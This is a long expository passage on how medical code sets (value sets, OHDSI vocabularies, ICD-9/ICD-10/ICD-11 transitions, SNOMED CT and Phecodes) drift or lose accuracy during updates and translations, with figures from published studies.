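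Several organizations had a similar problem with timolol. Their alerts recommended beta-blockers for patients who had coronary artery disease or were about to have bypass surgery. Timolol is a beta-blocker, but timolol eye drops treat glaucoma and cannot replace a beta-blocker that acts on the heart. The value sets included the drops, so the software counted glaucoma patients who used them as already taking a suitable heart drug. This error may have been in the beta-blocker lists from the start, unlike the one in the varenicline list, which was correct until the nasal spray appeared.

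This mistake is easy to make because RxNorm, a standard US code set for drugs, links drug classes and medical uses to active ingredients, and an ingredient code does not specify whether the patient swallows the drug or puts it in their eyes. RxNorm has separate codes for different forms of a drug, such as cyclosporine capsules and cyclosporine eye drops, but an author who builds a list from a class such as "beta-blockers" gets a list of ingredients, which covers every form of each drug. An ingredient-level list also covers new brands, so it would probably have prevented the carbamazepine failure, in which an alert missed a new brand, but it includes nasal sprays and eye drops as well as tablets.

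Reusing a value set for a new purpose can cause the same error even if the codes don't change. One organization built a study recruitment tool to find older people who took several blood pressure drugs. The tool used an existing list of those drugs that included minoxidil, which people also apply to their scalps for hair loss, so it selected some patients who were using minoxidil for their hair.

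Wright and colleagues recommend that value set authors consider restricting entries by how a drug is taken, even if the drug currently comes in only one form. They also suggest an automatic warning whenever an existing drug becomes available in a new form, which would have flagged the varenicline spray. For value sets already in use, they recommend searching for those that include the same drug in both a form that acts throughout the body and one that acts locally, because they found that such sets were often wrong.

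However, no single restriction suits every rule. One organization's software warned doctors about duplicate drugs only if the patient took both by the same route, so it gave no warning when a patient was taking one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, a combination likely to be inappropriate.

### Vocabulary updates in a research library

In the 2024 check of OHDSI's shared library, vocabulary updates had affected 343 of the 599 definitions (57%). Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues report in *Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM* that most of the source codes these definitions gained or lost had received new translations in OHDSI's crosswalks.

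The researchers also found 630 concepts in the definitions that were no longer "standard". An OMOP database uses standard codes for analysis, and when a code loses that status, newly converted records use its replacement if one exists. A definition that still uses the old code may then match no records. One definition of major surgery used the code "Diagnostic procedure" to exclude such procedures, but that code had become non-standard. Its suggested replacement was the much vaguer "Procedure by intent". If the exclusion stops working, the definition can start to include the procedures it was meant to exclude.

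Another 114 concepts had moved to a different domain, which determines the table where OMOP stores a record. The code for weakness, for example, moved from conditions to observations, although the code and its meaning stayed the same. A definition of symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, included this code and now had to cover the observations table as well. The databases available to the researchers contained more than 166 million records of weakness, so a definition limited to the conditions table could miss many of them.

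The 57% figure doesn't mean that more than half of the definitions selected the wrong patients, because the researchers did not run the definitions on patient data, and some of the changed codes may have been rare or unimportant. The library did not record which vocabulary version each author had used, so the researchers had to estimate it from dates.

### Difference reports

A difference report shows how an update would change a value set before anyone applies it. DeFalco, Molinaro and Blacketer, in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Vocabulary Evolution on Established Phenotypes*, describe a program that works out the full list of codes under the old and new vocabularies and then compares them:

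Added = V(new) − V(old)

Removed = V(old) − V(new)

The report marks added codes in green and removed codes in red. In a sample of eight definitions, one gained 179 codes and lost one, while the others gained two to 35 and lost none. A researcher could start with the definition that changed most, though a single common code can matter more than 179 rare ones.

A value set can contain the same standard codes before and after a vocabulary update but select different records, because OHDSI now maps a source code to a different standard code. Comparing the lists of standard codes can miss this change. Dymshyts and colleagues therefore compared the source codes that map to each value set under the old vocabulary with those that map to it under the new one.

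A later tool called Alathea also tracks changes in the crosswalk, the hierarchy and the domains. According to *Introducing Alathea*, the most recent update at the time had significantly affected only three of 1,479 definitions in Johnson & Johnson's library. The much higher figure from the 2024 check doesn't contradict this, because that check counted definitions with any detected change, however small, included changes that had built up over several releases, and covered a different library. Together, the two checks suggest that small changes are common and that few definitions need urgent attention after any one update, though researchers still have to find those few.

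### Corrections and drift

A difference report does not show whether a change is an improvement. The definition of heavy menstrual bleeding in OHDSI's library gained an ICD-9 code with nearly 30 million records in the researchers' databases. The code means "excessive or frequent menstruation", but the old crosswalk had translated it as the vague "finding of menstrual bleeding", which the definition did not include. The update corrected the translation, so the definition began to include patients it had wrongly missed.

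Removing codes can be a correction too. In a presentation on its August release, OHDSI (2026) lists ICD-9 codes for "unspecified abortion" that the crosswalk had translated as "induced termination of pregnancy". The original codes do not specify that the abortion was induced, so the new crosswalk uses a broader code. A study of induced abortions may therefore find fewer patients after the update, but the records of the patients it loses never supported that diagnosis. The same release corrected a code for fertility testing that the crosswalk had translated as a service for artificial eyes.

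Other changes make a value set worse. In an earlier presentation, on the February release, OHDSI (2026) reported that a tablet of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, had lost its link to the class "antihistamines for systemic use". A rule that relied on that link would no longer find the tablet.

An accurate change to the crosswalk can also break a definition. For its August release, OHDSI split many detailed cancer codes into simpler ones. For example, "Malignant melanoma stage IV M1a" became three codes, for melanoma, stage 4 and the type of spread. A definition that looks for the combined code must now require all three. The cancer revision removed standard status from 2,166 SNOMED CT codes.

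To tell a correction from drift, a reviewer has to compare the new list with the author's purpose, and many value sets have no clear record of it. A reviewer who doesn't know why the author left out a code cannot judge whether an update was right to add it. The 2011 audit found 67 duplicate value sets and 10 pairs that were nearly identical. *Value sets and the problem of redundancy in value set repositories* (Gold, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) found that this redundancy persists. When users find several value sets for the same condition, they often cannot tell whether the differences are mistakes or deliberate.

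### Maintenance in 2026

OHDSI now releases vocabularies every February and August. Until August 2024, users could download only the current version. They can now download earlier ones and see what changed between two releases, as Ostropolets and colleagues report. Before the August 2026 release, OHDSI used Alathea to assess how the changes would affect 1,383 value sets from research studies. In its presentation, OHDSI also warned users to check their definitions because findings about weight, growth and mental state had changed domains.

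For the February release, OHDSI used a language model to compare 49 changed translations with the old ones. The model chose the new translation in 44 cases, the old one in three, and neither in two. Human reviewers then approved all 49 changes. OHDSI also found no significant effect on existing definitions. These checks reduce the risk for the value sets that OHDSI examines, but a hospital or research group still needs to check its own.

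Institutions also have to coordinate their updates. If two hospitals in a study use different vocabulary versions, the same definition can select different kinds of patients at each. Roddy (2025) writes in *Managing Vocabulary in a Multi Site Data Repository* that the twice-yearly schedule has helped, but that there is still no standard procedure for moving from one version to the next.

CMS's *Annual Update* directs the developers of each US quality measure to check every year whether new, deleted or altered codes affect it. For the 2027 measures, CMS (2026) points users to an official tool for comparing the new value sets with those from earlier years. In its notes on what has changed, CMS (2025) states that the "Telephone Visits" value set gained eight codes "based on review by technical experts, SMEs [subject-matter experts] and/or public feedback". A hospital can learn from this entry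 which codes to add, but not whether the old list was wrong or the codes were new.

The notes can also be wrong. For a 2026 measure of treatment for substance use disorders, they listed 18 SNOMED CT codes and three billing codes as deleted, but a user found all of them still in the official value sets. The reply in ONC's *CMS 137V14- Clarification Needed* told users to follow the value sets and said the notes would be corrected. On January 2, 2026, CMS announced corrected notes for that year's measures in *Updated Technical Release Notes for the 2026 Performance Period* (2026) and left the value sets unchanged. A hospital that updated its software from the original notes could have removed codes that the measure still used.

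## The US move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, 2015

On October 1, 2015, hospitals and doctors across the United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for recording diagnoses. The government had twice postponed the change, which was originally set for 2013. The date of treatment decided which code set applied, according to the Chronic Condition Warehouse, which supplies Medicare and Medicaid data to researchers. A claim for a September visit needed ICD-9 codes even if the doctor submitted it in November. The switch was therefore almost complete within a month. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found that 99.8% of the diagnoses in a large set of private insurance claims were in ICD-10 that October.

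The old list had about 14,500 diagnosis codes and the new one has about 70,000. Many of the extra codes record details such as the side of the body or the stage of a pregnancy. Hospitals also switched from a list of 3,824 inpatient procedure codes to one of 71,924.

### The General Equivalence Mappings

To help with the change, the government published translation tables called the General Equivalence Mappings, or GEMs. For diagnoses, a forward file gives ICD-10 translations for every ICD-9 code, and a backward file gives ICD-9 translations for every ICD-10 code. The official user's guide, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), says that "GEMs are not crosswalks", because that word suggests the same mapping in both directions. They are still crosswalks in the broader sense, which allows the two directions to differ.

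Going there and back can therefore end at a different code. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, contains the entries for this round trip:

S35.411A (laceration of right renal artery) → 902.41 (injury to renal artery) → S35.403A (unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery)

ICD-9 does not record the side of the body here, so the backward file drops it, along with the type of injury. The forward file cannot restore either detail and gives the vaguest ICD-10 code. Other codes convert back unchanged, such as K83.1, obstruction of the bile duct, which becomes 576.2 and then K83.1 again.

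The choice between the forward and backward files matters even to a hospital that never translates a patient's record. Suppose the hospital needs an ICD-10 version of a rule that looks for 902.41. The forward file offers only S35.403A, so the new rule would miss a patient whose doctor had correctly recorded a laceration of the right renal artery. The user's guide recommends a "reverse lookup", a search of the backward file for every ICD-10 code that translates to 902.41. That search finds the lacerations on both sides. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* (Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues, 2018) reports that, across the whole list, the forward file reaches only 24% of ICD-10 codes, while the backward file reaches 70% of ICD-9 codes.

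Some entries add detail missing from the original code. The backward file translates Q36.1, a cleft in the middle of the lip, as 749.11, a complete cleft on one side, because there is no better match. Others join codes that have the same name but cover different diseases. Both lists have a code for "other specified bacterial diseases", but the ICD-10 version includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, which has its own code in ICD-9. Some codes have no translation. CMS's fact sheet *General Equivalence Mappings* gives the example of autopsy, which ICD-9 lists as a procedure but which can't reasonably be expressed in the new procedure list.

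The files mark inexact matches with an "approximate" flag, which is on for most entries. A programmer who loads only the code pairs loses that warning.

### Five classes of mapping

Caskey and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago sorted the mappings into five classes. The table gives their definitions, with matching examples from the official guides. The last column covers ICD-9 codes that internists billed in 2010 to Illinois Medicaid, a public insurance program for people with low incomes.

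| Class | Definition | Example | Share of internists' codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The two codes are equivalent | Obstruction of the bile duct: 576.2 and K83.1 | 34% |
| Class-to-subclass | One ICD-9 code becomes several ICD-10 codes | Microscopic blood in the urine: 599.72 becomes R31.1, R31.21 or R31.29 | 26% |
| Subclass-to-class | Several ICD-9 codes become one ICD-10 code | Primary tuberculosis, which ICD-9 divides by how the doctor confirmed it: 010.90 to 010.96 become A15.7 | 12% |
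| No transition | The ICD-9 code has no ICD-10 translation | Keyhole surgery converted to open surgery: V64.41 | 2% |
| Convoluted | Several codes on both sides have entangled mappings | Eclampsia, described below | 25% |

Eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. ICD-9 divides it by whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, and ICD-10 by the stage of pregnancy. The ICD-9 code for a woman who delivered, 642.61, can become eclampsia in the second trimester, in the third trimester or in labor. The second-trimester code can then become either 642.61 or 642.63, the code for a woman who had not yet delivered. Some translations work in only one direction. The forward file translates 642.62 as O15.2, eclampsia after birth, but 642.62 is not among the four backward translations HHS lists for O15.2.

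Because the trimester does not show whether the woman delivered in the same episode, the mapping's designers could have linked every code to every other. They had to simplify, so they wrote rules to limit the number of alternatives and linked the "unspecified" codes in each list only to each other, although the meanings differ.

The best-known finding from the Illinois research is that 36% of mappings are convoluted. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) attributes this figure to an analysis of 24,008 billing diagnoses in the 2010 Medicaid data. Becker's ASC Review, a trade publication, instead reported it as the share of codes overall, with wide variation by specialty, from 5% in hematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. For the internists, convoluted codes accounted for 22% of visits and 30% of payments.

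A convoluted mapping can still be correct. Caskey and colleagues had practicing internists review 295 codes, of which 235 were frequently used convoluted codes and 60 were heavily used codes from simpler classes. The doctors judged 56% of the translations consistent with the original diagnosis. They found that 12% lost an important distinction, as when "angina decubitus", chest pain that comes on while lying down, became "other forms of angina pectoris". Another 13% meant something clinically different; for example, pain in several joints became pain in one unspecified joint. The remaining 18% split or overlapped in ways the doctors found confusing. The reviewers often disagreed at first (kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so these percentages depend partly on clinical judgment.

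### Measuring ambiguity

The five classes put a code with two possible translations alongside one with hundreds. Conditional entropy measures the difference. If X is the code someone has and Y is the code they want to recover, it is:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the share of records with code x, and p(y | x) is the share of those records for which y would be the right translation. The result, in bits, is zero if the known code always determines the right translation, and one if there are always two equally likely translations.

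For example, the ICD-10 code F22, delusional disorders, has three ICD-9 translations: 297.0, 297.1 and 297.2. If each is right for a third of patients, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If 90% of patients belong under 297.1 and 5% under each of the others, it falls to about 0.57 bits, because a guess of 297.1 would usually be correct. Suppose a database has 100 records. Twenty have code F22, with the three translations equally likely, and 80 have the bile duct code, which has only one translation. The conditional entropy of the database is 0.2 × 1.58 + 0.8 × 0, or about 0.32 bits per record.

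*Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* (Niyirora, 2021) applied two related measures to the 2015 GEMs. One adds up the uncertainty in each character of the new code. The other is log₂ v, where v is the number of valid translations, counting each permitted combination of codes as one. This equals the conditional entropy for a single starting code if all its translations are equally likely.

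By the second measure, diagnosis codes averaged 0.30 bits going forward and 0.07 bits going back. At least three-quarters of the codes scored zero in each direction, so a minority accounted for all the ambiguity. The worst ICD-9 diagnosis code scored 9.06 bits, which corresponds to more than 500 valid translations. Procedure codes were far more ambiguous, averaging 3.03 bits going forward, with a median of 2.58 bits, or six translations. Niyirora left out codes with no match and had no data on how often hospitals used each code, so the averages describe the tables rather than patients' records. Niyirora recommends that hospitals weight the scores by their own use of the codes before deciding where to train staff.

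A translation with a score of zero can also lose detail about the diagnosis. The laceration code S35.411A has only one ICD-9 translation, 902.41, so the choice of code is certain. The loss appears only when someone tries to translate 902.41 back to ICD-10. If 902.41 stood for equal numbers of right and left lacerations and nothing else, a person who knew only that code would lack one bit of information about the original. To measure lost detail, an analyst has to calculate the entropy of the original code given its translation, using the mix of patients in the records.

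### What happened to disease counts

Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of hospital inpatients in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, that found sudden changes in the number of patients with each condition in late 2015, ranging from −8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to +10.9% for psychoses. These numbers should have continued roughly as before if coding had captured the same illnesses before and after the switch. Other results in their review were more reassuring. In a random sample of a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, diagnoses of 34 chronic conditions were largely consistent, although patients were more likely to have a recorded diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and less likely to have one of arthritis.

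Ellis and colleagues examined the change on a much larger scale, using 2.1 billion person-months of data from 2010 to 2017 on people under 65 with private insurance through an employer. They grouped the diagnosis codes in three ways and, for each month, measured how many people had at least one diagnosis in each group.

In the World Health Organization's (WHO) 19 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, no count jumped by as much as 20%. Smaller changes were common, and for 11 chapters a straight line through the whole period fitted significantly worse than a line with a break. Counts were much less stable in two more detailed groupings, the 127 condition categories (HHS-HCCs) that the Department of Health and Human Services uses to adjust payments to insurers and a set of 282 categories from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In each grouping, the counts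 for about 16% of categories immediately rose or fell by 20% or more.

| HHS category | People per 10,000 in September 2015 | Immediate change |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −31.6% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% |
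| Congestive heart failure | 11.82 | +4.1% (not significant) |

The number of heart attacks counted under the HHS grouping more than doubled in a month in 2015 because the grouping began to include a common type called non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction, named for its pattern on a heart tracing. The AHRQ grouping, applied to the same claims, already included this type and showed no meaningful change in heart attacks.

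Patients also appear to have moved from one diabetes category to another. By the rates in the table, the category with chronic complications gained about 25 people per 10,000, while the one without complications lost about 22. A doctor using ICD-9 could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate codes, and the HHS software would not necessarily connect them. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the software counts as a complication. Such moves don't affect counts for the broad chapters, because the patient stays in the same chapter. The chapters are therefore safer for comparing years, but they are of little use for counting a specific condition such as heart attacks.

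### Payment formulas

Insurers in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces receive or pay money according to how sick their members are, which the formula estimates using the HHS categories (HHS-HCCs). Managed care plans and other insurers also use the AHRQ categories for payment and for judging the quality of care. The WHO chapters mainly serve public health statistics.

Ellis and colleagues warned of potentially large effects on payments but did not measure any. The marketplace formula moves a fixed amount of money among the plans in a region, so a change that raises every plan's counts equally may have little effect. A plan could still gain or lose if its members had more of the affected conditions than its competitors' members. The researchers expected a greater risk in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients, because the counts there also help determine the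 total paid.

Evidence on how ICD-10 affected doctors' revenue comes mostly from surveys. In a 2016 survey of 17,236 physicians that Kusnoor and colleagues cite, 70% said that ICD-10 had little or no effect on revenue, 24% said it had reduced revenue and 6% said it had improved it. Billing records from one academic eye clinic were more informative. The rate at which insurers refused claims for coding reasons nearly doubled, but the clinic's total revenue did not change over the following year.

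Temporary arrangements may have softened the effects. CMS published a separate reimbursement mapping that converted ICD-10 claims back into ICD-9, so that payment systems built for the old codes could still price them. It also announced that for the first 12 months it would not deny claims only because a code was not specific enough. This leniency helped doctors get paid, but as Caskey and colleagues point out, it probably made the level of detail in that year's data vary widely.

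### Separating the causes

A break in a count may come from the translation between lists, a change in how people choose codes, or a real change in health. After October 2015, doctors and coders chose ICD-10 codes directly for most claims, so the GEMs did not translate them. The GEMs could still alter the counts by changing which new codes belonged to a category or which codes a doctor saw on the screen. The jump in heart attacks came from how a category was defined. The same doctors were treating the same patients, and the AHRQ grouping stayed level.

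Doctors' diagnosis menus are harder to study because they differ between hospitals. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covered ten health systems with more than eight million members. Seven of eight mental health categories showed no sudden break. In the eighth, psychosis excluding schizophrenia and related disorders, the monthly rate fell from 48 to 33 people per 100,000. The Medicare study had found an increase in psychoses, but it covered hospital inpatients and may have defined the category differently.

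Doctors in these systems can type a description of the problem and pick from a list of suggestions, each linked to a code. At one site with a large decrease, the software linked 31 descriptions to the ICD-9 code for unspecified psychosis, of which 11 contained the word "confusion" and five "dementia". In the ICD-10 version, those descriptions led to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none. At a site with a smaller decrease, 13 of the 14 descriptions under the old code contained the word "psychosis". The decrease was also greatest among people aged 65 or older, who are more likely to be confused because of dementia or a physical illness.

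Stewart and colleagues did not check patients' notes, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the lower count may be more accurate. A program that used the old codes to find people with early psychosis would have included some who were only confused, and the switch would have removed them without anyone revising the program.

Instructions to coders can have a similar effect. *Interrupted time series design* (Slavova, Costich and colleagues, 2018) analyzed hospital stays for injuries in Kentucky from 2012 to 2017. New ICD-10 guidelines required coders to record an injury as accidental if its intent was unknown or unspecified. The share of injuries coded as accidental immediately rose by 3.34 percentage points, and the share coded as undetermined fell by 3.39. Someone counting possible suicide attempts from the undetermined group would have seen a drop that did not reflect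 a change in patients' behavior.

Other effects were temporary. In September 2015, 91.7% of Kentucky's injury records had a code for the cause of the injury. The figure fell to 83.7% in October and returned to 91.6% in November. Insurers do not require these codes, so coders struggling with a new list may have left them out. Injuries from overexertion had no code of their own for the first year under ICD-10, so the researchers did not estimate a trend for them.

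Slavova and colleagues separated sudden changes from gradual ones with this model:

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D(t) + b₃A(t) + error

Y(t) is the count or percentage in month t. D(t) is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on, and A(t) is the number of months since the switch, starting at 1 in October 2015. The coefficient b₂ measures the jump at the switch, and b₃ measures the change in slope afterward. A large jump that lasts is probably due to coding, since the health of a whole population rarely changes in one month. A change in slope is more ambiguous. In Kentucky, the trends for assaults, firearm injuries and traffic injuries changed slope without a significant jump, which could reflect real changes. The researchers tested other dates for the change in slope, because the new codes cannot have caused a change that began before October 2015.

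But coding habits can also change slowly. Ellis and colleagues found that doctors rarely used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 and began to use them regularly only in 2017. New codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals explain part of the continuing rise in diabetes with complications. A real trend and a coding jump can also occur together. Research cited by Stewart and colleagues found that opioid-related hospital stays rose by 5% a quarter before the switch, 14.1% between the last quarter in ICD-9 and the first in ICD-10, and 3.5% a quarter afterward. The steady increases may reflect a worsening epidemic, but most of the extra rise in that quarter probably came from the change in codes.

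Coding the same cases twice, once under each version, is the clearest way to rule out a change in health. The US did this for its 1999 switch to ICD-10 for causes of death. Researchers coded about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 this way, as Kusnoor and colleagues describe. Under ICD-10, Alzheimer's disease entered the ten leading causes of death in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. For the 2015 switch, according to the review, researchers had generally not established whether breaks came from the mappings, coding errors or the codes themselves. That uncertainty affects anyone using records from both periods, including developers of sepsis prediction models.

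### The move to ICD-11

ICD-11 is the successor to ICD-10 and, since 2022, the only version that WHO recommends and updates. It has nearly 55,000 codes for diseases, injuries and causes of death, compared with about 14,400 in the international version of ICD-10. Users can also combine codes to add detail. For example, a coder can record age-related osteoporosis by attaching the extension "ageing-related" to a more general osteoporosis code. Two hospitals could therefore record the same diagnosis at different levels of detail while both using ICD-11 correctly.

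Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision*, tested how moving to ICD-11 might affect two comorbidity indices. These scores summarize a patient's illnesses, and researchers use them to predict outcomes such as death in the hospital. The Charlson index has 17 weighted categories of illness and the Elixhauser index has 30. The team translated diagnoses from hospital stays in the MIMIC-IV database into ICD-11, then calculated each patient's scores from both the original and the translated codes.

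| Original codes | Index | Average score before | Average score in ICD-11 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Charlson | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.74 |
| ICD-10 | Elixhauser | 6.52 | 7.44 | 0.77 |
| ICD-9 | Charlson | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| ICD-9 | Elixhauser | 5.40 | 7.39 | 0.62 |

Both scores describe the same hospital stays, so the patients appear sicker only because of the translation and the way the researchers assigned ICD-11 codes to the categories, not because of their health or their doctors' coding habits. The researchers gave each ICD-11 code the category of the ICD-10 codes that map to it, so a patient may have acquired a category through a broad code shared with a more serious illness. The largest increase, 37% in the average Elixhauser score, was in the ICD-9 records, which had been translated first into ICD-10 and then into ICD-11.

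A hospital might try to correct the scores by calculating new weights. The researchers did this, using deaths to estimate the weights separately for each version, and found no significant correlation between the old and new weights for either index. That result is less certain than the change in the scores because their statistical procedure removes categories one at a time, and a small difference in the data can change which ones remain.

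The experiment also cannot show what will happen when doctors choose ICD-11 codes themselves. Only 337,167 of the 431,231 hospital stays met its conditions, which included having an ICD-11 translation for every diagnosis. Records coded directly in ICD-11 could be more accurate than translated ones, because doctors can add detail that no translation table can recover, but new menus and instructions could also create breaks like those of 2015.

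Adoption of ICD-11 has been slow. WHO set a minimum target of five years for developed countries, so one that started in 2022 would finish in 2027 at the earliest. When Nikiema and colleagues published their study in March 2024, some countries had run pilots, but many health systems had not yet adopted ICD-11 for routine use. The United States still records diagnoses in ICD-10. In Canada, Quebec's public insurer was still using both ICD-9 and ICD-10 for billing in 2024, and Alberta a modified version of ICD-9.

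## Whether translated codes still select the right patients, 2018–2026

When a country changes its code set, disease counts can shift both because the codes differ and because doctors and coders behave differently. Researchers can isolate the effect of translation by translating existing records and checking whether a disease definition still selects the same patients. For broad diseases such as diabetes, a careful translation from ICD to SNOMED CT can misclassify fewer than three patients in a thousand. Narrow diagnoses and careless translations can produce much larger errors.

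### Nine disease definitions

Hripcsak and colleagues tested nine definitions from eMERGE, a US research network that links medical records to genetic data. Two were for heart failure, and the others were for type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, appendicitis, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), cataract, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. They tested only the code lists and left out other criteria, such as drugs or dates. A patient met a definition if any code on its list had ever appeared in the patient's record.

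The records covered more than five million patients at NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University. They contained about 30 years of ICD-9 codes, followed by ICD-10 codes from October 2015. Because the OMOP database keeps the source codes, the team could run each original ICD-9 list on the untranslated records and treat the resulting group as correct. It then ran a SNOMED CT list on the translated records and counted the differences:

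Error rate = (patients wrongly added + patients missed) / patients in the correct group

For each definition, the researchers wrote a SNOMED CT list by hand to imitate the original and generated four others automatically. The simplest automatic method used only the crosswalk's target for each ICD-9 code. Another also included every code below those targets in the SNOMED CT hierarchy. The table gives the number of misclassified patients in the ICD-9 data for seven of the nine definitions.

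| Disease | Patients in the correct group | Hand-written list | Automatic, targets only | Automatic, with all narrower codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 75,312 | 0 | 0 | 1,262 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27,861 | 23 | 108 | 943 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 125,342 | 33 | 34 | 1,318 |
| ADHD | 14,399 | 19 | 1,362 | 1,362 |
| Cataract | 50,879 | 50 | 50 | 2,491 |
| Crohn's disease | 4,679 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
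| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,655 | 0 | 0 | 25,103 |

The error rate of the hand-written lists never exceeded 0.15%. The simplest automatic method did about as well for most diseases, so writing lists by hand helped mainly with ADHD. The researchers left out the SNOMED CT code that 314.0 shares with the unwanted 314.00, but all four automatic methods included it, which gave them an error rate of 9.5%.

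The largest error was for rheumatoid arthritis, where adding all the narrower codes brought in more than twice as many wrong patients as there were right ones, an error rate of 260%. The original list contains a code for "rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies", and the SNOMED CT code it maps to probably has many other joint diseases below it.

Leaving out the narrower codes can miss patients, because ICD-10 is more detailed than ICD-9 and its codes often become narrower SNOMED CT codes. The team extended each definition to ICD-10 by deciding, code by code, what its creators would have wanted. On the combined records, the simplest automatic method missed 1,486 patients with type 2 diabetes. Including all the narrower codes found them but wrongly added 1,317 others. A second hand-written list, designed for both versions of ICD, missed 30 patients and wrongly added three.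 The team estimated that such a list took between an hour and two days to write.

The highest error rate for these second lists was 0.26%, for rheumatoid arthritis. This figure is less certain than the 0.15% for ICD-9 data, because the same people decided which ICD-10 codes were correct and wrote the SNOMED CT lists as part of a single process. Another team might have interpreted the original authors' intentions differently.

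### Why so few patients changed groups

Hripcsak and colleagues had expected a small effect because common codes may have better matches than rare ones, and because a patient often has several related codes. For example, the hand-written list for type 1 diabetes had to leave out the shared code for diabetic coma, but only 23 patients had no other code to keep them in the group.

The hypothetical hospital's rule for finding comas in type 1 diabetes was narrow, with no other codes to make up for a mistranslated one. The low error rate for type 1 diabetes as a whole is therefore weak evidence of how well such a rule would perform.

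The researchers also compared translation errors with other errors in medical records, citing estimates that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong and that staff enter 0.5% of notes in the wrong patient's record. Translation adds few errors by comparison, but each one recurs for every patient with the same code, so it can remove one kind of patient from a study entirely. The researchers acknowledge that the misclassified patients could have been the most important ones, although the codes responsible did not seem clinically unusual. An earlier study they cite found that translation barely changed estimates of drug effects.

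Translation even improved one definition. It was meant to exclude patients with heart failure but listed only ICD-9 code 428 and its subcodes. The team used the SNOMED CT hierarchy to find relevant codes elsewhere in ICD-9. With the revised list, they identified 1,332 patients whom the list imitating the original had missed.

### Kidney diagnoses in Phecodes

Translating codes into broader categories deliberately removes detail. Phecodes combine related diagnoses because a disease with few patients gives a genetic study little statistical power, as Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*. For example, three ICD-9 codes for depression become one category. At the time, 1,866 Phecodes covered 15,558 ICD-9 codes.

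Wu and colleagues translated most ICD-10 codes first into ICD-9 and then into Phecodes, accepting even the translations that the government's General Equivalence Mappings flag as approximate. The resulting map still worked well in a test of a genetic variant associated with heart disease. The variant's odds ratio for coronary atherosclerosis, a measure of how strongly the two are associated, was 1.60 in both the ICD-9 and the ICD-10 data. The team also reviewed the records of 30 patients who had a chronic disease under the ICD-9 map but not in later ICD-10 data, and found that the new map had caused none of the losses. That review covered only common diseases and could not detect patients whom the map had wrongly added.

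The kidney study by Nestor and colleagues looked at much more specific diagnoses. Its three specialists rated 39% of Phecode matches as poor, 40% as fair because they lost some detail, and 22% as good. One Phecode category can combine IgA nephropathy with membranous nephropathy, two kidney diseases with different causes, outlooks and treatments.

Such a merger can weaken or strengthen a genetic study, depending on the variant. Suppose 20% of people without kidney disease carry a variant, compared with 30% of people with IgA nephropathy and 20% of people with membranous nephropathy. In a merged category with equal numbers of both diseases, 25% of patients carry it. The difference from people without kidney disease falls from ten percentage points to five, so a study needs roughly four times as many patients to detect it, but the merger only doubles the number available. If the variant were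 equally common in both diseases, the merger would double the number of patients without weakening the effect. Nestor and colleagues left it to future research to find out how often merging changes genetic results.

Their ratings also give a mixed picture of merging:

| Kidney codes in the same Phecode | Matches rated | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 42 | 36% | 7% | 57% |
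| 3–4 | 51 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| 5–9 | 112 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 10 or more | 333 | 41% | 52% | 6% |

The largest categories had very few good matches, but codes that were alone in their Phecode had the highest share of poor matches. The link between heavier merging and lower ratings was uncertain. The odds ratio was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.14 once the researchers allowed for the similarity of codes within a Phecode. That interval includes 1, which would mean no association.

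A separate analysis found that merging was associated with fewer good ratings but not with more poor ones. Merging may therefore explain why many matches were only fair. Some of the poor matches probably came from overly broad categories, such as "diabetes mellitus" and "other symptoms/disorders of urinary system".

The specialists saw only the labels, so they did not consider a code's place in its hierarchy or what a researcher wanted to use it for. Nestor and colleagues stress that they are not criticizing Phecodes, which lose detail on purpose so that researchers can study thousands of diseases at once.

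### Why SNOMED CT coverage ranges from 35% to 98%

The specialists rated SNOMED CT favorably, but their ratings exclude the 383 kidney codes that the crosswalk did not cover. Of all 585 codes, 34% had a good match in SNOMED CT and 21% had one in Phecodes.

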